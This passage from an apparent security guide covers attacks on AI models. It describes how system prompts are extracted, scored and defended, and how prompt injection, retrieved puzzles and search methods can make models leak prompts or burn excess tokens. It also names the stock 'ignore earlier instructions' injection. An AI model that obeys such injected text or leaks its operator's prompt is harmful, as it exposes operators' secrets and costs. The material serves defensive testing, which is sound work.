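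| Recovered text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the instruction | 59.11 | 84.00 | 96.72 |
| Keeps the meaning | 2.54 | 27.27 | 86.53 |

All three scores run from 0 to 100. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the texts share, so the reversed text scores higher for copying the sentence. BERTScore is meant to be more forgiving of paraphrase because it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that words or texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The reversed text still gets the higher BERTScore.

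Comparing one embedding for each whole text helps detect paraphrase but is poor at distinguishing texts on the same subject. When Li and colleagues' warehouse assistant was asked to continue its prompt from the opening words, it returned its usual stock report with the fields blank and said it needed a product code. That reply scored 82.91 for sentence similarity, close to the 85.24 for a nearly complete reconstruction of the prompt. The blank report disclosed only its layout, which any user of the assistant sees.

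Structural keyword matching, in which a language model first picks the key terms to look for, separates these two texts much better, at 43% and 100%. But it would probably miss the reversed calendar instruction, which still mentions the calendar, the upcoming meetings and the summary.

A second language model can judge meaning directly. *PSM* (2025), which studies how to harden prompts against extraction, combines a ROUGE-L threshold of 90% with a judge that looks for paraphrases. The judge's instructions give credit only to text that fully preserves the prompt's meaning, so a reply that disclosed only the refund ceiling would not count as a leak. In the encoding study by Sahu and colleagues, the judge counted disclosure of any part of the prompt. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which criteria the judge used.

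To measure functional similarity, the tester runs the same model once with the real prompt and once with the recovered one, then compares the results rather than the prompts' wording. Li and colleagues asked ten general questions, such as what the assistant's role was and how it would handle an unsafe request. Questions like these would not reveal whether the recovered prompt had the right refund limit. For agents, the researchers also compared actions. Prompts recovered by the rival methods often led to similar-sounding text, but most of them did not reproduce the agents' actions at all.

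### Checking without the real prompt

A black-box tester cannot calculate the first four measures, because each requires the real text. The tester can instead ask the developer, look for a published copy, or check whether repeated attempts produce consistent text.

When Yang and colleagues had a developer's contact details, they asked the developer whether the recovered text was genuine. Otherwise they checked whether the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies to a request, and two researchers then reviewed the logs separately. They contacted 368 developers and counted 1,064 leaking applications, so most of their findings probably rest on repetition and review. Some leaked prompts contained access keys, and the developer of a popular travel planner cancelled a key after hearing from the researchers. A working key is as good evidence of a real leak as a canary, since a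 model could not have made it up.

Agreement between attempts is better evidence when someone has measured how often it is wrong. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito collected 16,000 extractions of prompts they already knew and trained a small model to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, given the other attempts on the same target. When the estimator was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time on every model they plotted except the weakest, where it was right about 80% of the time. The targets were models from 2023 with no defences, and all of them had a prompt, so the estimator was never tested on a target with nothing to leak.

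They also tried a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, whose prompt an Anthropic employee had posted. They extracted the prompt in several languages and translated the results back into English. The versions agreed with each other, but they lacked three sentences of the posted prompt and included one that wasn't in it. The posted copy dated from 4 March 2024 and the extraction from 13 March, so the researchers suggest that Anthropic had edited the prompt in between. This is plausible, because a model inventing a prompt separately in each language would be unlikely to leave out the same three sentences. A published copy can support an extracted prompt even if the two don't match exactly.

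### JustAsk's 41 successes

JustAsk reports success on all 41 models, judging success by how closely the recovered texts from different attempts agree. It computes embeddings of the texts and measures two similarities, one between two answers to the same kind of request and one between answers to different kinds. The consistency score is the average of the two, and a score of at least 0.7 counts as success. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.891 and 0.856, for an average of 0.874.

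If a model is reading from a fixed text, its answers should stay much the same however the question is worded, but they should vary if it is making things up. The researchers chose the threshold after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. Of the 41 models, 37 would pass at a threshold of 0.75, 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85.

Three checks support the method. The text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI publishes, and included details such as the tags around the policy section. One prompt extracted from Claude Code closely matched Piebald AI's copy. Consistency and similarity to the real prompt had a correlation of 0.94 as conversations went on, though the paper does not say how many extractions this covers.

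There was a prompt to find in all three checks, but most of the 41 models may not have had one. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, where there is normally no operator's prompt unless the caller sends one. *Just Ask* assumes a hidden prompt in its threat model, but never says that the researchers sent one or that the companies behind the models added any. Some companies may add text of their own, and Grok's result suggests that xAI does, although Grok could also have learned the published text in training.

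A model with no system prompt could still give answers that agree with each other. Companies train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model that reflects on its guidelines will tend to describe itself that way. The paper's worked example of a high-confidence success is a pair of such descriptions with a similarity of 0.891. One says the assistant is helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests, and the other says nearly the same in different words.

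The researchers' grading of the recovered texts supports the same conclusion. They classed 68% (28 models) as weak, with a basic identity and generic principles, 29% (12 models) as strong, with specific rules and priorities, and only Grok's text (2%) as verbatim. They also found that 96% of the recovered prompts, including those from Claude Code, mentioned avoiding harm. They take this to mean that the industry's prompts have converged, but the models could equally have been describing their training.

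The 11 models that named the wrong developer are the clearest problem. No company is likely to write a rival's name into its own system prompt. The researchers attribute the confusion to training data that contained other models' output, so at least this part of the text did not come from a prompt. All 11 still count as successes. Step3 passed with a score of 0.770 despite naming three different developers.

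Claude Opus 4.5 shared some principles when first asked but said it had no verbatim document to disclose. If it had no operator's prompt, that was true. The researchers recorded the attempt as partial and continued until a five-message conversation produced a fuller description, which they recorded as a success.

The consistency score also tracked accuracy poorly in the few cases where the paper gives both figures for the same model. Claude's consistency was higher than Gemini 3 Pro's (0.874 against 0.850), but when the researchers gave each model a known prompt, the text they recovered from Claude was less accurate (0.600 against 0.702). The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different prompts. The known prompts are also flawed, since the researchers built them from each model's description of itself in the first experiment. A model that always described itself that way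 could score well without using the prompt.

Consistent answers are weak evidence that a model has a prompt if models without one are nearly as consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models with a prompt give consistent answers, and so do 90% of models without one. A tester who thought a model equally likely to have a prompt or not should raise the estimate only from 50% to 51% after seeing consistent answers. The real percentages are unknown because *Just Ask* reports no run on models known to have an empty prompt, though such a run would take little effort.

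Where no public prompt exists, the score measures agreement, not accuracy, as the paper acknowledges in its limitations section. The claim of 41 successes is therefore too strong. JustAsk can recover much of a real prompt, as it did from the open-source Gemini CLI, and it obtained Grok's policy text. But training alone is enough to explain the 28 weak texts. The 12 detailed ones could have come from real prompts or from training, and finding out which would require confirmation from the companies or a run with an empty prompt.

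### Sorting a recovered text

A tester can classify recovered text as confirmed, probable or unsupported. It is better to classify each line separately, because a single reply can combine a real tool name with invented rules.

1. **Remove what proves nothing.** The tester strikes out any detail that appeared in their own messages or on the shop's public pages. They also send the same requests to the same model with an empty system prompt, through an account of their own, and strike out whatever comes back there too. A tester who does not know which model the shop uses can try several likely ones.
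2. **Compare with the ground truth.** If a canary appears, or the owner finds the line in the copy saved on the day of the test, the line is confirmed. A translated or encoded line counts once someone has decoded it and the meaning matches. A match in meaning has to include any "not" or "never", so a person should read it.
3. **Ask again.** Without ground truth, the tester repeats the request in new conversations and then words it differently. Yang and colleagues' bar of seven matches in ten is a reasonable one to borrow, provided that the detail is too specific for the model to reach by habit.
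4. **Test a prediction.** The tester works out what the assistant would do if the line were real, and tries it in a new conversation. It has to be a new one, because an assistant that has just invented a rule may go on to follow it.

A line that passes the last two steps is probable, and everything left over is unsupported. Here are four lines that a tester might recover from the shop's assistant:

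| Recovered line | What the checks find | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite and honest, and refuse harmful requests | The model says the same with an empty prompt | Unsupported |
| Refunds above $50 need a manager | Eight of ten new conversations give the figure, and the assistant grants $45 but refers $55 to staff | Probable |
| A passage in French about returned kettles | It names the invented village from the staff returns policy | Confirmed |
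| A database password | It appears once and never again | Unsupported |

The $50 ceiling needs the fourth step more than most lines do, because fifty is a round number that a model inventing a refund limit could easily choose every time. The requests for $45 and $55 give stronger evidence because they test what the assistant does, not what it says about itself. They establish that a limit lies between the two amounts, but not the prompt's wording. The line is confirmed if the owner then finds it in the saved copy.

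An unsupported line may still be real. The first line may well be in the shop's prompt, since many developers write something like it, but its appearance in a reply is not evidence of a leak. The password is probably invented, but the tester should still report it to the owner the same day, marked as unsupported. The owner can check it in a minute, and if it is real, the shop will need to change it before anyone else finds it.

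## What a leaked prompt gives an attacker and how far it can be protected

What an attacker can do with a leaked prompt depends mostly on what the developer put in it. Yang and colleagues recovered prompts from 1,064 public applications, and every prompt described its application's task and rules well enough for someone to copy the application. Far fewer contained anything more dangerous. About 5.1% gave workflow details such as tool names and parameters, 4.7% included private documents, and 2.9% gave the developer's personal details. Another 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed access keys, private service addresses or similar secrets, and 0.8% set out rules for resisting attacks.

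### What each kind of content enables

| Content | What a reader can do with it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Use the account directly, without the model | Remove them from the prompt and replace them |
| Limits and roles that only the model enforces | Pick a rule worth talking the model out of | Enforce them in code |
| Filter rules | Word a request so that no rule applies | Check outside the model; secrecy buys some time |
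| Tool descriptions | Name a real tool in an injected instruction | Permission checks inside each tool |
| Style and task instructions | Copy the product | Secrecy, if the owner cares |

Deleting a leaked credential from the prompt is not enough, because whoever read it still has it. OWASP advises keeping such data in systems that the model does not access directly. At the shop, the code behind the order lookup can hold the database password, so the model can look up an order without receiving the password.

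If one prompt describes what both customers and staff may do, a customer can gain staff access just by persuading the model that they work there. OWASP recommends separate agents for separate levels of access, each with the fewest permissions its job requires. The shop's staff would then have a separate assistant behind a staff login.

Filter rules are harder to redesign, because some judgements, such as whether a message is abusive, need a model. OWASP suggests having an independent system inspect the output. If only that system holds the rules, the assistant cannot reveal them, though an attacker can still work out their limits by trial and error. Keeping the rules private therefore has some value.

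The model needs tool descriptions to call the tools, so a developer can't take them out of the context. The shop should assume that customers will read them and make the lookup service safe even if they do. For style instructions, secrecy is the only sensible remedy, because the harm from a leak is just that a competitor can read them.

### Whether a leak helps the next attack

Yang and colleagues cite two reported flaws as evidence that prompt leaks lead to more serious attacks. In Windsurf, an AI coding tool, attackers could use details from the leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. In an email assistant, crafted messages could expose the prompt and also bypass the assistant's controls. The second case is weaker evidence because the same injection did both, so the attacker may not have needed the prompt to bypass the controls.

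Li and colleagues tried to measure the help. They define the adversarial utility of a recovered prompt as

success rate of a later attack with the recovered prompt − success rate without it.

For chatbots, the later attack was a prompt injection that tried to make GPT-4o print a set phrase under each of 150 system prompts. It worked 13.3% of the time without any recovered text and 76.7% of the time with the prompt recovered by ExtraHerO, the paper's own method.

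| Source of the recovered prompt | Key terms recovered | Injection success | Adversarial utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% | 27.3 |
| PRSA | 5% | 52.7% | 39.3 |
| Plain requests | 17% | 54.0% | 40.7 |
| Asking the model to continue from the opening words | 20% | 66.7% | 53.3 |
| T-GPS | 10% | 70.7% | 57.3 |
| ExtraHerO | 31% | 76.7% | 63.3 |

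The 6.0% figure for chatbots in the paper's abstract is ExtraHerO's lead over the best rival method. The adversarial utility, as the paper defines it, is a gain of 63 points, which is very large.

Not all of the increase comes from the prompt, because the two attacks also differ in wording. Without the recovered text, the message told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which is the best-known form of injection and one that companies train models to resist. With the recovered text, the message asked the model to say the phrase to acknowledge receiving the text that followed, which sounds much more harmless. The wording seems to matter, since output2prompt recovered almost none of the real key terms and still raised the success rate by 27 points. ExtraHerO's prompts did 36 points better than output2prompt's, which is probably nearer to the value of knowing the real contents. Even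 that is a guess, because output2prompt's reconstructions get the general subject right, which may account for some of its 27 points.

For the six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer, the later attack was text on a web page meant to make the agent abandon its task. Without a recovered prompt, the text was a plain instruction to finish. With one, a model first searched the recovered prompt for the agent's stop command, and the text included that command. This is a much clearer example of reconnaissance, because an outsider would otherwise have to guess the command's name. The attack's success rates against these agents appear only in a chart. The abstract's 30.5% for agents, like the 6.0%, seems to be the lead over rival extraction methods, not the gain over having no prompt.

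The attack was less effective on one of the agents, BrowserUse. A partial leak was still enough for the researchers to send that agent to a page of their choosing, using another leaked action that opens a tab.

A tester at the shop can run a cleaner version by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the enclosed text: nothing, an invented prompt for a similar shop, the recovered prompt, and the real prompt from the owner's saved copy. The real prompt shows the most that any leak could add. Each version needs a fairly large number of attempts. If the attack works in 20 of 100 attempts with the invented prompt and 35 of 100 with the recovered one, the difference is 15 points with a 95% margin of error of about 12, so the true gain could be as low as 3 points. The attack's goal should also be something that costs the shop money, such as an $80 refund, because making the model print a silly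 phrase doesn't get past any check in the refund software.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

The simplest protection is a line in the prompt forbidding disclosure. *Just Ask* tested this on four models with known prompts and scored how similar in meaning the recovered text was to the real prompt. A second version of the defence described the known types of attack in detail and told the model how to respond to each.

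| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple line cut the average by 6.0%, and the detailed warning cut it by 18.4%. These figures are hard to interpret because unrelated texts also score well above zero on this kind of measure. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) attacked a model that had no system prompt, and their "recovered" text still scored 73 out of 100 against the prompt it was supposed to match. Text recovered from an undefended prompt scored 91, so perfect protection would have lowered the score by only about 20%. *Just Ask* used a different embedding model, so its score for unrelated text will be different, but the paper does not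 report it.

When Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction against ExtraHerO, the similarity between the recovered and original prompts fell only from 81 to 73, but the share of key terms recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The recovered prompts still described the assistant but contained far fewer specifics. The instruction had no effect on output2prompt and PRSA, which don't involve asking for the prompt. None of the attacks had been adapted to the defence, so the fall to 15% probably overstates the protection.

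Rewording a system prompt can also reduce leaks. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite loose confidentiality statements as explicit rules: never disclose any part of the secret or anything that would help reconstruct it, refuse requests that would do so, and put this rule above all others. The rewritten prompts named no format, yet the leak rate for requests in the TOML configuration format fell from 63% to 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 91% to 41% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers did not report whether the assistants became less helpful.

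*PSM* uses a model to write a short protective passage for the end of the prompt and repeatedly refine its wording. The developer needs no access to the target model beyond sending it messages.

### Checking the reply before it goes out

An output filter compares each reply with the system prompt and withholds the reply if they match too closely. The version in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) sends a stock refusal if the reply contains the whole prompt or repeats more than a set number of its words in a row. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that looked for five matching words in a row and concluded that such filters are insufficient, because a reworded copy of the prompt gets past them.

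A filter that compares meanings instead of words can still miss leaks if the comparison is poor. Jiang and colleagues tried a filter based on embeddings, and a request to output the prompt in French could get past it because the embedding model was trained mostly on English. Strict filters also block legitimate answers. The shop's assistant is supposed to quote the returns policy to customers, but a filter that treats five words of that policy as a leak would block those quotes.

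A filter's refusals can reveal the information it is meant to hide. Jiang and colleagues gave an email-drafting assistant a hidden limit of 100 words and a guard that returned nothing whenever it detected a leak. They then asked the assistant to repeat a sentence stating the limit, changing the number each time. The sentence came back unchanged unless the number was close to 100, so the missing replies revealed the limit. A customer could look for the shop's refund ceiling in the same way.

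PromptKeeper, their own defence, avoids this by never refusing. It works in two steps. The first measures how confident the model was in its reply:

*M* = average of log *P*(token), taken over the tokens of the reply,

where *P*(token) is the probability the model gave each token, given the system prompt, the question and the reply so far. A model that is copying its prompt tends to be very sure of each next token. If every token had a probability of 0.99, *M* would be about −0.01, against −0.69 for tokens with a probability of 0.5. PromptKeeper compares *M* with two sets of earlier replies, one produced with the prompt and one without it. If the reply looks too much like the first set, the second step discards it and generates another using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only generic instructions. The attacker receives an ordinary answer either way.

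In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, PromptKeeper reduced the word-overlap score of direct attacks from 56 to 13, the same as when the model had no prompt to leak. PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply. Operators have these probabilities if they run the model themselves, but commercial providers often do not supply them in full. The defense can also make replies worse. Since the first reference set consists of ordinary replies that follow the prompt, the test can flag a reply for following it well, and the customer then gets an answer generated without the shop's prompt.

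### Taking the readable prompt away

Another group of defences replaces the written prompt so that the model has nothing readable to repeat. A soft prompt is a list of numerical vectors fed to the model in place of word embeddings. Software adjusts the vectors until the model behaves as it did with the written prompt. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method. The researchers ran 105 extraction attacks on it and found few apparent hits, including one where the reply only used the word "poetic". ProxyPrompt, by Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), also replaces the original prompt with a proxy that does the same job but should be useless to anyone who extracts it. Papernotes' summary page, *ProxyPrompt*, classes it as a soft-prompt method and gives a protection rate of 94.70% over 264 configurations.

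SysVec (Cao et al., 2025) encodes the system prompt's instructions as vectors and adds them to the model's intermediate layers, so the prompt is no longer in the context.

Yang and colleagues compared several of these defences on a common benchmark of 50 realistic prompts, with 200 attack requests for each model and about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt. A language model scored both the leakage and the quality of the ordinary answers from 1 to 10. These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B:

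| Protection | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 | Control of the prompt |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | Token probabilities |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | Access to the model's input vectors |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | Access to its internal layers |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | Access to the model's input vectors |

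PromptKeeper leaked much less on the other two models, with a leakage of about 2.5, but its answers there were worse. Obfuscation and SysVec nearly stopped the leaks but lost a good deal of quality, because the software tunes the vectors on a limited set of example questions that don't cover every rule in a complicated prompt. In a trial on working agents, obfuscation preserved a simple persona but damaged an agent with many rules and one that searched documents.

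Yang and colleagues developed AREA themselves, which is a reason for some caution about its good score. It keeps the written prompt and the protective instruction, then adds a short soft prompt trained to keep the model's attention on the instruction. Training takes about nine minutes per prompt on one powerful graphics processor, compared with 39 minutes for obfuscation. The defence weakened when the researchers rewrote requests over 90 rounds and kept those that came closest to the real prompt. Similarity rose to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrase. This is a worst case, because a real attacker could not select requests that way without already having the prompt.

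The shop rents its model, and could use none of the methods that need access to the model's vectors unless the provider offered them.

### Watching what users send

Some defences inspect the question instead. *Proxy Barrier* first passes each message to a second model whose only task is to repeat it. If the message contains an instruction strong enough to make that model do something else, the repetition fails and the software blocks the message. The paper reports effectiveness of up to 98.8%. The check would presumably still let through a series of polite questions about how returns work, because the second model could repeat each one.

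AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues described in October 2026, looks for such sequences. A small classifier first scores each message individually and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold set from 10,000 harmless queries. Repeated rewordings of the same request form a large connected group. A statistical test picks out groups whose total similarity is unusually high, and a neural network trained on the shape of such groups decides whether they look more like extraction or like someone editing an essay. If they look like extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

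The detector caught between 91.14% and 100% of attack queries mixed into harmless traffic and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless queries. Against two attacks that adapt to the model's replies, it cut the rate of exact system prompt recovery from 73–95% to 1% or less. It adds about 33 milliseconds per query and doesn't need access to the system prompt or the reply.

False alarms matter more at the shop than in the tests, where one query in ten was hostile. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 messages, AdvGuard would catch perhaps 95 of the 100 hostile ones and, at its worst false-alarm rate, flag about 3,400 innocent ones. The shop allows no more than 2 wrongly refused questions in 200, and at that rate AdvGuard would refuse about 7. But the rate was well under 1% in many of the test settings, so the shop would have to measure it on its own customers' questions.

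AdvGuard's threat model excludes several accounts working together and attacks that arrive through documents or tools, so AdvGuard would miss an attack by the courier company that writes into the shop's order records. It treats each session separately, so an anonymous visitor who opens a new browser window may start with a clean history. The group analysis starts only once a group has 30 messages. The eleven-turn conversation in *Just Ask* would have ended well before then, leaving only the single-message classifier, which caught 69% of hostile queries when the researchers ran it alone on conversational traffic.

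### Retesting after a fix

A developer who receives a report of a leak will often block only what the report describes, which may leave the system just as vulnerable to other requests. Sahu and colleagues found that a change as small as asking for "the" system instruction instead of "your" system instruction could produce a different outcome on the same model. On GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompts reduced the share that leaked through disguised characters from 41% to 7%, but reduced the share that leaked through structured formats only from 98% to 67%. A retest that used only disguised characters would have made the rewriting look successful.

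The tester should therefore keep back some requests that the developer has never seen. They should aim at the same content by other routes, such as another language, a configuration file, a paraphrase, or a few innocent questions in a row. If the shop lets the tester log each reply before the filter acts on it, the retest can also show which part of the system did the work. These counts are invented, for a developer who responded to a leak by adding a filter for matching words:

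| Request (50 new conversations each) | Leaks before the fix | Leaks in the model's raw replies after it | Leaks that reach the customer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the text | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Put it in a configuration file | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Translate it into French | 15 | 16 | 16 |

The model leaks its prompt as often with the filter as without it. The filter blocks the plain copies and most of the copies formatted as configuration files, but none of the French translations. A tester who saw only the result for plain copies (first row, last column) would have closed the finding while other leaks were still getting through.

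After the fixed requests, the tester should spend an agreed number of messages attacking the new defence with full knowledge of how it works, as Yang and colleagues did with AREA. If the defence is a filter, this includes checking whether its refusals reveal anything. The tester should also rerun the 200 genuine customer questions, in case the fix has made the assistant refuse more of them.

If the fix changed the system's design, the tester should check the system directly instead of through conversation with the model. The old database password should no longer work, and the refund service should reject an $80 refund when the tester sends the request without going through the model. The tester should record whether the developer removed the content, moved the rule into code, or made the text harder to extract. Only the third result depends on how long an attacker keeps trying, and the tester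 will need to repeat that test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

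## Making a single model call expensive

A model call becomes expensive when someone gets the model to read or write far more than the question needs. The shop's normal call reads 2,000 tokens, writes 300 and costs $0.0105. If a visitor's question made the model write 32,000 tokens instead, most of them hidden reasoning, the call would cost:

- input: 2,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.006
- output: 32,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.480
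- total: $0.486

That is about 46 times the normal price. The price rose less than the output, which grew 107-fold, because the cost of the input stayed the same. An attacker would need 206 such calls to cost the shop $100, instead of about 9,500 normal ones.

### What sets the cost

A model reads its whole input in one pass, then writes the reply one token at a time, with another pass for each new token. This is the main reason output costs more than input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a call to whoever runs the hardware as

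*C* ≈ *κ*(*L*in + *L*reasoning + *L*out),

where each *L* is a number of tokens and *κ* is the average cost of handling one. The shop's bill works the same way, except that input and output have separate prices. The reasoning term is the easiest for an outsider to inflate, because the model decides how long to reason and the shop cannot tell in advance. Raising the bill to $0.486 through input alone would take nearly 160,000 extra tokens, the length of a long novel, and a simple size limit would block that.

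Long replies can also delay other people's calls or make them fail. Suppose the shop ran its own server, which could write eight replies at once at 100 tokens a second each. A normal reply would finish in 3 seconds and a 32,000-token reply in more than five minutes, so an attacker who triggered eight of the long replies would make every other customer wait that long. The hardware also keeps intermediate results in memory for every token of every running call, and if the memory ran out, calls would start to fail.

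An expensive call can therefore cost money, cause delay or cause an outage, and OWASP lists the three harms separately. Which one matters most depends on who owns the hardware. A company that pays by the token gets a larger bill, while its provider handles most of the extra load. A company with its own server pays about the same but risks delays and outages. Liu and colleagues point out that companies selling flat-fee subscriptions pay for the extra computation, since the subscriber's fee doesn't change.

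### Sponge examples

The first attacks of this kind predate today's chatbots. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues published work on sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. For instance, some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy to process.

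An attacker with full access to the model can calculate which changes to an input will make the model use more resources. Without that access, the attacker can use a genetic algorithm, which tries a batch of inputs, keeps those that use the most resources and varies them to make the next batch. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes both approaches for image models.

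*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the original attacks raised energy use and delay to roughly 30 times normal on language models whose internals the attackers knew. In a test on a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Sponge examples are less reliable on current language models. According to *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the original method overloaded cross-attention, a component that translation models use and most chatbots lack. In the paper's tests, sponge examples raised the average output length from 179 tokens to 834 on one small chat model, Alpaca, but only from 358 to 432 on another, Koala.

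### Suppressing the stop signal

Dong and colleagues built Engorgio to attack chatbot-style models. Such a model ends its reply by producing an end marker, which has some probability of appearing at every step. If that probability were a constant *p*, replies would average 1/*p* tokens, so lowering it from 1% to 0.1% would lengthen the average reply from 100 tokens to 1,000. In practice the probability changes from token to token, and Engorgio works by lowering it at every position.

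This attack requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Software starts with random text as long as the longest permitted reply. It uses the weights to calculate how changing each token would affect the probability of the end marker, and adjusts the text up to 300 times to make that marker less likely. The adjustments also keep the text predictable to the model. The attacker can then send only the first 32 tokens, and the model tends to keep writing similar text without stopping.

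The researchers tested 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Samantha, a chat model, averaged 3,952 tokens out of a permitted 4,096, against 314 for ordinary requests, including the prompt in both cases. But the main results for chat models come from runs with very little randomness. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a more typical level of randomness reduced Samantha's average from 944 tokens to 406, and only 24% of runs then reached the limit.

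Dong and colleagues also ran a model on a rented server with a mix of attackers and ordinary users. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, was enough to make ordinary users wait much longer in the queue, although the server took no longer to write their replies.

### Asking for too much

An attacker without the weights can make the model do more work by asking for a very long answer. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) automates this with a method called AutoDoS. A helper model, GPT-4o, splits a broad question into many sub-questions and removes the overlaps. AutoDoS then asks the target to answer all of them in detail and rewrites the instructions until the target covers nearly everything or reaches its output limit. The request also includes a misleading statement about length to make it look modest.

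The study covered 11 models from six families. GPT-4o wrote 16,384 tokens and most of the others wrote 8,192, the maximum in each case. Requests written for one model often worked on another, though a request tuned on Llama 8B produced only 10 tokens from GPT-4o mini.

On a simulated server, eight simultaneous AutoDoS requests caused a crash, while 64 ordinary requests used 45% of the memory. The study's best-known figure, a 250-fold rise in latency, applies to only one model, Ministral; the figure for Gemma was 20-fold. This latency is the inverse of the number of requests the server completed per unit of time, not the delay a customer would notice. Total time per request rose about 18-fold, from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds.

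### Making the model reason for longer

Reasoning models make this kind of attack easier because the customer never sees most of what they write. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these models can produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3.

**Excessive Reasoning Attack.** *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds ten tokens to the end of a question. Like Engorgio, the method needs the model's weights. It searches for tokens that make the model more likely to produce a long sample answer, more likely to use words such as "Wait" that often begin a new line of thought, and less likely to stop.

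The suffixes lengthened reasoning about school maths problems from 574 to 1,914 tokens on one small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and from 169 to 1,531 on another. Accuracy did not fall, so a user checking the answers would not have noticed a problem. The suffixes worked less well on models they were not built for. They added between 199 and 398 reasoning tokens on OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. On DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, the suffixes from one source model lengthened the reasoning and those from the other shortened it.

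In the **OverThink** attack (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), the attacker hides a puzzle in a web page or document that the model retrieves, with a plausible reason for the model to solve it before answering the user. The puzzle arrives through retrieved text, so the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor an account with the victim. At the shop, the courier company could put such a puzzle in a tracking update.

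Easier puzzles can make a model reason for longer than harder ones. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suspect that many small, checkable steps encourage a model to keep going back over its work. They have a language model write variations on a puzzle, then keep the variations that produce the most reasoning over several runs.

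They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The attack increased reasoning most on o1, from about 160 tokens to 7,440 on questions about short encyclopaedia passages, and every answer was still correct. Setting o1 to low effort helped only partly. On another set of questions, the attack still raised its reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940.

A later revision of the paper adds newer models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, produced 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable. However, these are totals under attack, so a model that reasons more about everything would show the same rise. The extra tokens raise the cost in either case. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents.

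**ThinkTrap** searches for an expensive prompt using only the length of the replies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of random points, each described by 20 numbers.
2. A fixed formula turns each point into a prompt of 20 tokens, using the vocabulary of a publicly available model.
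3. The software sends each prompt to the target and records the length of the reply.
4. It moves the search towards the points that gave the longest replies and draws the next batch from there.

The search worked on eight models accessed through a commercial service, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A reply of 4,096 tokens counted as a success. Finding a successful prompt cost about $0.02 for DeepSeek-R1, $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.44 for an OpenAI model. A prompt found on one model usually had little effect on an unrelated one.

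These tests on commercial services measured only reply length. To study delay and outage, the researchers used their own server with four older graphics cards, an 8-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. They sent ten attack prompts a minute. Each took about four minutes of computing, so the queue kept growing, and after about 80 prompts the memory ran out and many requests failed. The experiment shows that a slow stream of requests can bring down a small server, but it doesn't show that the same attack would affect Google or OpenAI.

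**ReasoningBomb** trains a model to write prompts that make a victim model reason for a long time. Liu and colleagues reward the attack model using a small network that predicts, from an open model's internal state, how long that model would reason. The prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas measuring the reasoning directly takes longer as the prompts improve. The attacker therefore needs one open model for training but not the weights of the eventual target. The prompts are short and read like ordinary hard problems.

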